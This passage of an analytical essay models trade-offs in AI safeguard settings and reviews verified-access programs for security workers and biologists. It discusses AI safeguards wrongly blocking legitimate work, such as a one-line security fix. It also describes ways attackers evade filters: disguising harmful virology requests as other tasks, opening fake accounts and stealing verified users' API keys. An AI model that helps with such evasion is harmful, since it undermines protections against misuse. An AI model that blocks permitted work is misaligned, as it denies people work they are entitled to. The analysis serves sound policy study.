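and the largest loss on any task is 30. No single setting had an average below 2.26 or a largest loss below 30. Each task now has the lowest loss available for it, so the regret is zero everywhere and the average rule and the worst-case rule no longer conflict.

Separate settings work only if the developer knows which task each request belongs to. A program can sort requests by their content, but anyone who wants help with a dangerous virus has a reason to disguise the request as coding or general biology.

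To see what disguise does to the result, suppose that the virology loss of 100 under the loose setting consists of 95 units from misuse and 5 from wrongful blocks. Under the strict setting, the loss of 30 consists of 5 from misuse and 25 from wrongful blocks. If a share f of the harmful virology requests pass as another task, they meet the loose setting, while honest virologists still face the strict one. The loss on virology becomes

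25 + 5(1 − f) + 95f = 30 + 90f

and the average loss becomes 1.56 + 0.9f.

| Arrangement | Average loss | Loss on virology |
|---|---|---|
| Loose setting for everything | 2.26 | 100 |
| Medium setting for everything | 3.10 | 40 |
| Strict setting for everything | 8.40 | 30 |
| Separate settings, no disguised requests | 1.56 | 30 |
| Separate settings, 11% disguised | 1.66 | 40 |
| Separate settings, 50% disguised | 2.01 | 75 |
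| Separate settings, 78% disguised | 2.26 | 100 |
| Separate settings, all disguised | 2.46 | 120 |

A developer who cares about the average should prefer separate settings to the loose one until about 78% of harmful requests get past the sorting program. A developer who follows the worst-case rule would abandon separate settings at a much lower rate. The strict setting's largest loss is smaller than that of separate settings as soon as any harmful requests pass, and the medium setting's is smaller once more than 11% pass. If every harmful request passes, separate settings are worse than the loose setting for everyone, because they stop no additional attackers and still block virologists.

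The calculation may overstate the harm from disguised requests, because it assumes they get answers as useful as plain requests would. Someone who has to present a question about a virus as a programming exercise may get only part of what they need. But the sorting program can also mistake general biology for virology. If it did so for 30% of general biology requests, the average loss would rise to about 2.26, even with no disguised attacks.

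### Looser settings for verified users

Sorting requests by task also doesn't help honest virologists, who face the strict setting however well the program works. To help them, the developer has to know who is asking. Users' claims about themselves in a prompt are poor evidence of who they are, and such claims did little to help legitimate users in the tests by Campbell and colleagues and by Weidener and colleagues. Under verified access, the developer checks people outside the conversation and applies a looser setting to the accounts of those who pass.

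Suppose the developer keeps separate settings for each task and gives verified virologists the loose one. Let v be the share of honest virology requests that come from verified accounts, and w the share of harmful ones that do. If nobody disguises the task, the loss on virology is

30 − 20v + 90w

With half of the honest requests verified and no harmful ones, this is 20, and the average loss over all tasks falls from 1.56 to 1.46. The program does more good than harm as long as w is less than about 22% of v. With v still at one half, it would break even if 11% of harmful requests came through verified accounts, or 1.1% if misuse did ten times as much damage as in the example. The case for verified access therefore depends on keeping nearly all attackers out, especially when the possible damage is large.

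### Anthropic's program for security workers

Anthropic has exempted some users from its filters since at least 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. In 2026 the company ran two larger programs for cybersecurity. Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos to organizations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on other models for vetted security workers.

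The second program at first had a single level. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval message from September, limits the looser safeguards to the uses the applicant had described. On October 6, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table is based on the program's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks an organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

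| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unblocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
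| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In July, Anthropic said it would block penetration testing and exploit writing until it could better identify legitimate users. It now identifies them with documents. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show, for example, a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This makes the organization responsible for getting permission, which a classifier can't check, but Anthropic still can't see whether any particular test was approved.

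At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program also leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so an attacker who gets into a penetration tester's account gets no extra help with virology. A developer that loosened every safeguard for trusted users would lose that protection.

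Members must let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption from storage for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. When Anthropic changed its rules for organizations with agreements that it would store nothing, it said it would delete their data after 30 days unless its automated systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. Storage partly replaces blocking, because staff can review suspicious work afterwards and withdraw access. That is reasonable when mistakes do limited damage, but a review a week later is little use if a single answer has already done irreversible harm.

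Verification also covers only the people who were checked. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, which it can get if its own staff run the model and clients see only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which the firm's customers write their own prompts, since those customers would be using a looser setting without approval. Approval is less selective on Team plans, a subscription for small groups, where the looser setting applies to every member, including those who do no security work.

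### Programs for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved scientists Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place. By September 1, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants and planned to admit more scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the successor to Mythos 5.1 is also available to vetted organizations through the verification programs.

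OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the safeguards still block help with weapons and other acute risks, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse. Institutions apply through their account representative, so a scientist whose employer isn't a customer has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI also has a program for security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in it and then applied to Anthropic's program, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

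The companies don't give enrollment totals in their descriptions of these programs, so an outsider can't estimate v for any of them. The 10,000 places in Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) are for free or discounted subscriptions, not looser safeguards.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, has published a more general plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It covers models trained on biological data, such as those that predict how readily a new virus will spread. Developers often let people download these models. Anyone with a complete copy can remove its guardrails and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back.

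The framework puts each tool at one of four levels of risk. Developers may release a tool at the lowest level to anyone. At the other three, users must show that they are legitimate, and the requirements become stricter as the risk rises. A developer that hosts the model itself and provides access through an API can apply the requirements for a lower level of risk, because it can monitor use and keep the guardrails working.

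Carter and Butchello point to existing practice. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an API, but lets only academic and other noncommercial users download the full model. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, asks users for an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. Light checks like these stop fewer impostors than a passport check does, but far more people can pass them. A chatbot developer could use them for a setting between those for the general public and for fully verified experts.

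### Delay and identity documents

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer who blogs as ./techtipsy describes asking Claude Code whether a product he worked on had any easily fixed security problems. It found one that needed a single changed line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objects that, to protect his own service, he would have to wait several business days for an exemption from the safeguards, give up any exemption from data storage and hand over a passport, and might still be turned down. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), running on servers in the European Union. It demonstrated the flaw, helped to fix it and confirmed the repair. He adds that criminals use models without safeguards.

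Some of these complaints are fairer than others. Anthropic does ask for photo ID and can refuse applicants, but organizations that already have a storage exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page gave a target waiting time of seven business days, and the later version gives two days for Defense Access. The page also says that nobody needs verification to patch a known issue. If the filter stopped a simple patch, it made a mistake that a better classifier would fix, but if it stopped the engineer from proving that the flaw could be exploited, it was enforcing the policy, because confirming flaws requires Defense Access.

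Applying for verification makes sense for someone who does security work every day, because people apply once and benefit for as long as they remain approved. Occasional users have less reason to apply. Suppose that applying takes five hours and each wrongful block wastes 15 minutes. A user must then avoid 20 blocks to recover the time spent applying. A specialist whom the filter blocks every week reaches that point in under five months, while a product engineer whom it blocks twice a year needs ten years. Many occasional users will sensibly never apply, even if they would certainly qualify, and will keep facing the default safeguards or use another company's model.

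The engineer's point about criminals is the same as the earlier one about attackers who move between products, and it applies to verification as well as to blocks. It is weaker when the restricted model is much better at attacks than the alternatives, so a developer has to judge separately for each ability whether attackers could get it elsewhere.

### Who can't qualify

An independent penetration tester can get only Defense Access, because Anthropic reserves Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing, for organizations. To qualify, a small company needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm with skilled staff could be rejected because of its registration date alone. Red Team members must also have background checks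 and company-controlled devices, which cost proportionately more for a firm of three people than for a bank.

Access also depends on nationality and location. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Anthropic says it may turn down an organization for several reasons, including the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses, and the risk that an authority could force it to share access. The company is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

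Careful identity checks don't remove these risks, since an honest laboratory may be unable to refuse its own government. But a rule based on country also shuts out scientists who pose no danger, some of whom may study a disease where it spreads. Carter and Butchello argue that developers should design their criteria so that anyone with a legitimate use can qualify, even in unusual circumstances. In the formula for verified access, shutting out honest users lowers v. This is worth doing only if it lowers w by at least about a fifth as much, or by a fiftieth as much if misuse is ten times as harmful. Developers who fear a catastrophe will therefore accept shutting out many honest users, who have no say in the estimate of harm behind that decision.

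### False identities, unclear purposes and stolen accounts

Some people hide who they are from AI companies, and the clearest evidence concerns those who try to train competing models by distillation. Anthropic reports that distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), a covert distillation campaign was the only case in the company's September report on misuse that involved a Fable or Mythos model. Most accounts require only an email address, so opening thousands of fake ones costs little. Requiring photo ID and business records makes each false identity much more expensive, though a state or a large company could still afford a few.

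Confirming a user's identity doesn't establish what they plan to do. In another case from the September report, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with an application for research funding. The proposed work would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous. Checking the user's passport would not have shown which outcome was more likely, because a qualified scientist with an excellent record could have proposed the same project. A program for biologists therefore has to judge the work as well as the person. Both companies seem to accept this, since OpenAI considers the intended use and Anthropic's September approval message covered only the uses the applicant had described.

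An attacker can also steal a verified user's account. Anthropic's 2025 report lists exploiting trusted users' exemptions as one way an attacker might get lasting help with a weapon, although the company thought this unlikely. The company paid outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, and especially for markets selling keys from exempt organizations. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, so anyone who copies the key can use the account too.

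The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each account has a 0.1% chance of theft in a year, an organization with 75 approved users has about a 7% chance of losing at least one, and a program with 10,000 users has a more than 99.99% chance. Attackers need only one account and can look for the least protected one. This is a good reason for the limits of 75 and 25 users on the tiers that unblock the most dangerous work.

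Anthropic also requires members to protect their accounts. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login and new API keys at least every seven days. If a key is replaced weekly and leaks at a random time, it keeps working for another three and a half days on average. From December 15, 2026, members must use login methods that resist phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving away their details) and can no longer use long-lived keys. These measures reduce theft by outsiders, but only monitoring or the remaining blocks can stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

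### The default setting

Each of these programs still has a default setting for people who haven't applied, don't qualify or are waiting for approval. In cybersecurity, the default is strict. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. The developer still needs a rule for choosing that default. It also has to choose a setting for each tier, and a single tier can cover very different tasks. Defense Access, for example, covers both studying malware and responding to a break-in. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

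Verified access by itself does little to reduce the loss from a strict default. In the three-task example, the strict setting has an average loss of 8.40 when the developer applies it to every task. If every honest virologist then got the loose setting and no attacker did, the average would fall only to 8.20. Programmers and people with ordinary biology questions account for 8.10 of the original loss, and they have no reason to apply for a virology program. Separating the tasks lowers the average to 1.56. A developer who relies on verified access to resolve complaints about over-blocking may therefore satisfy the experts but leave most of the loss in place.

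Verification can even justify a stricter default for unverified users. Suppose that 1 virology request in 100 is harmful. If half of the honest requests move to verified accounts and none of the harmful ones do, about 1 in 50 of the remaining requests is harmful. The odds that a remaining request is harmful have roughly doubled, so under the rule for cost-sensitive thresholds, the developer should block some requests that it would previously have answered. If 90% of the honest requests move, about 1 in 11 of the rest is harmful. The stricter filter then affects students, independent researchers and scientists in countries that the program doesn't cover.
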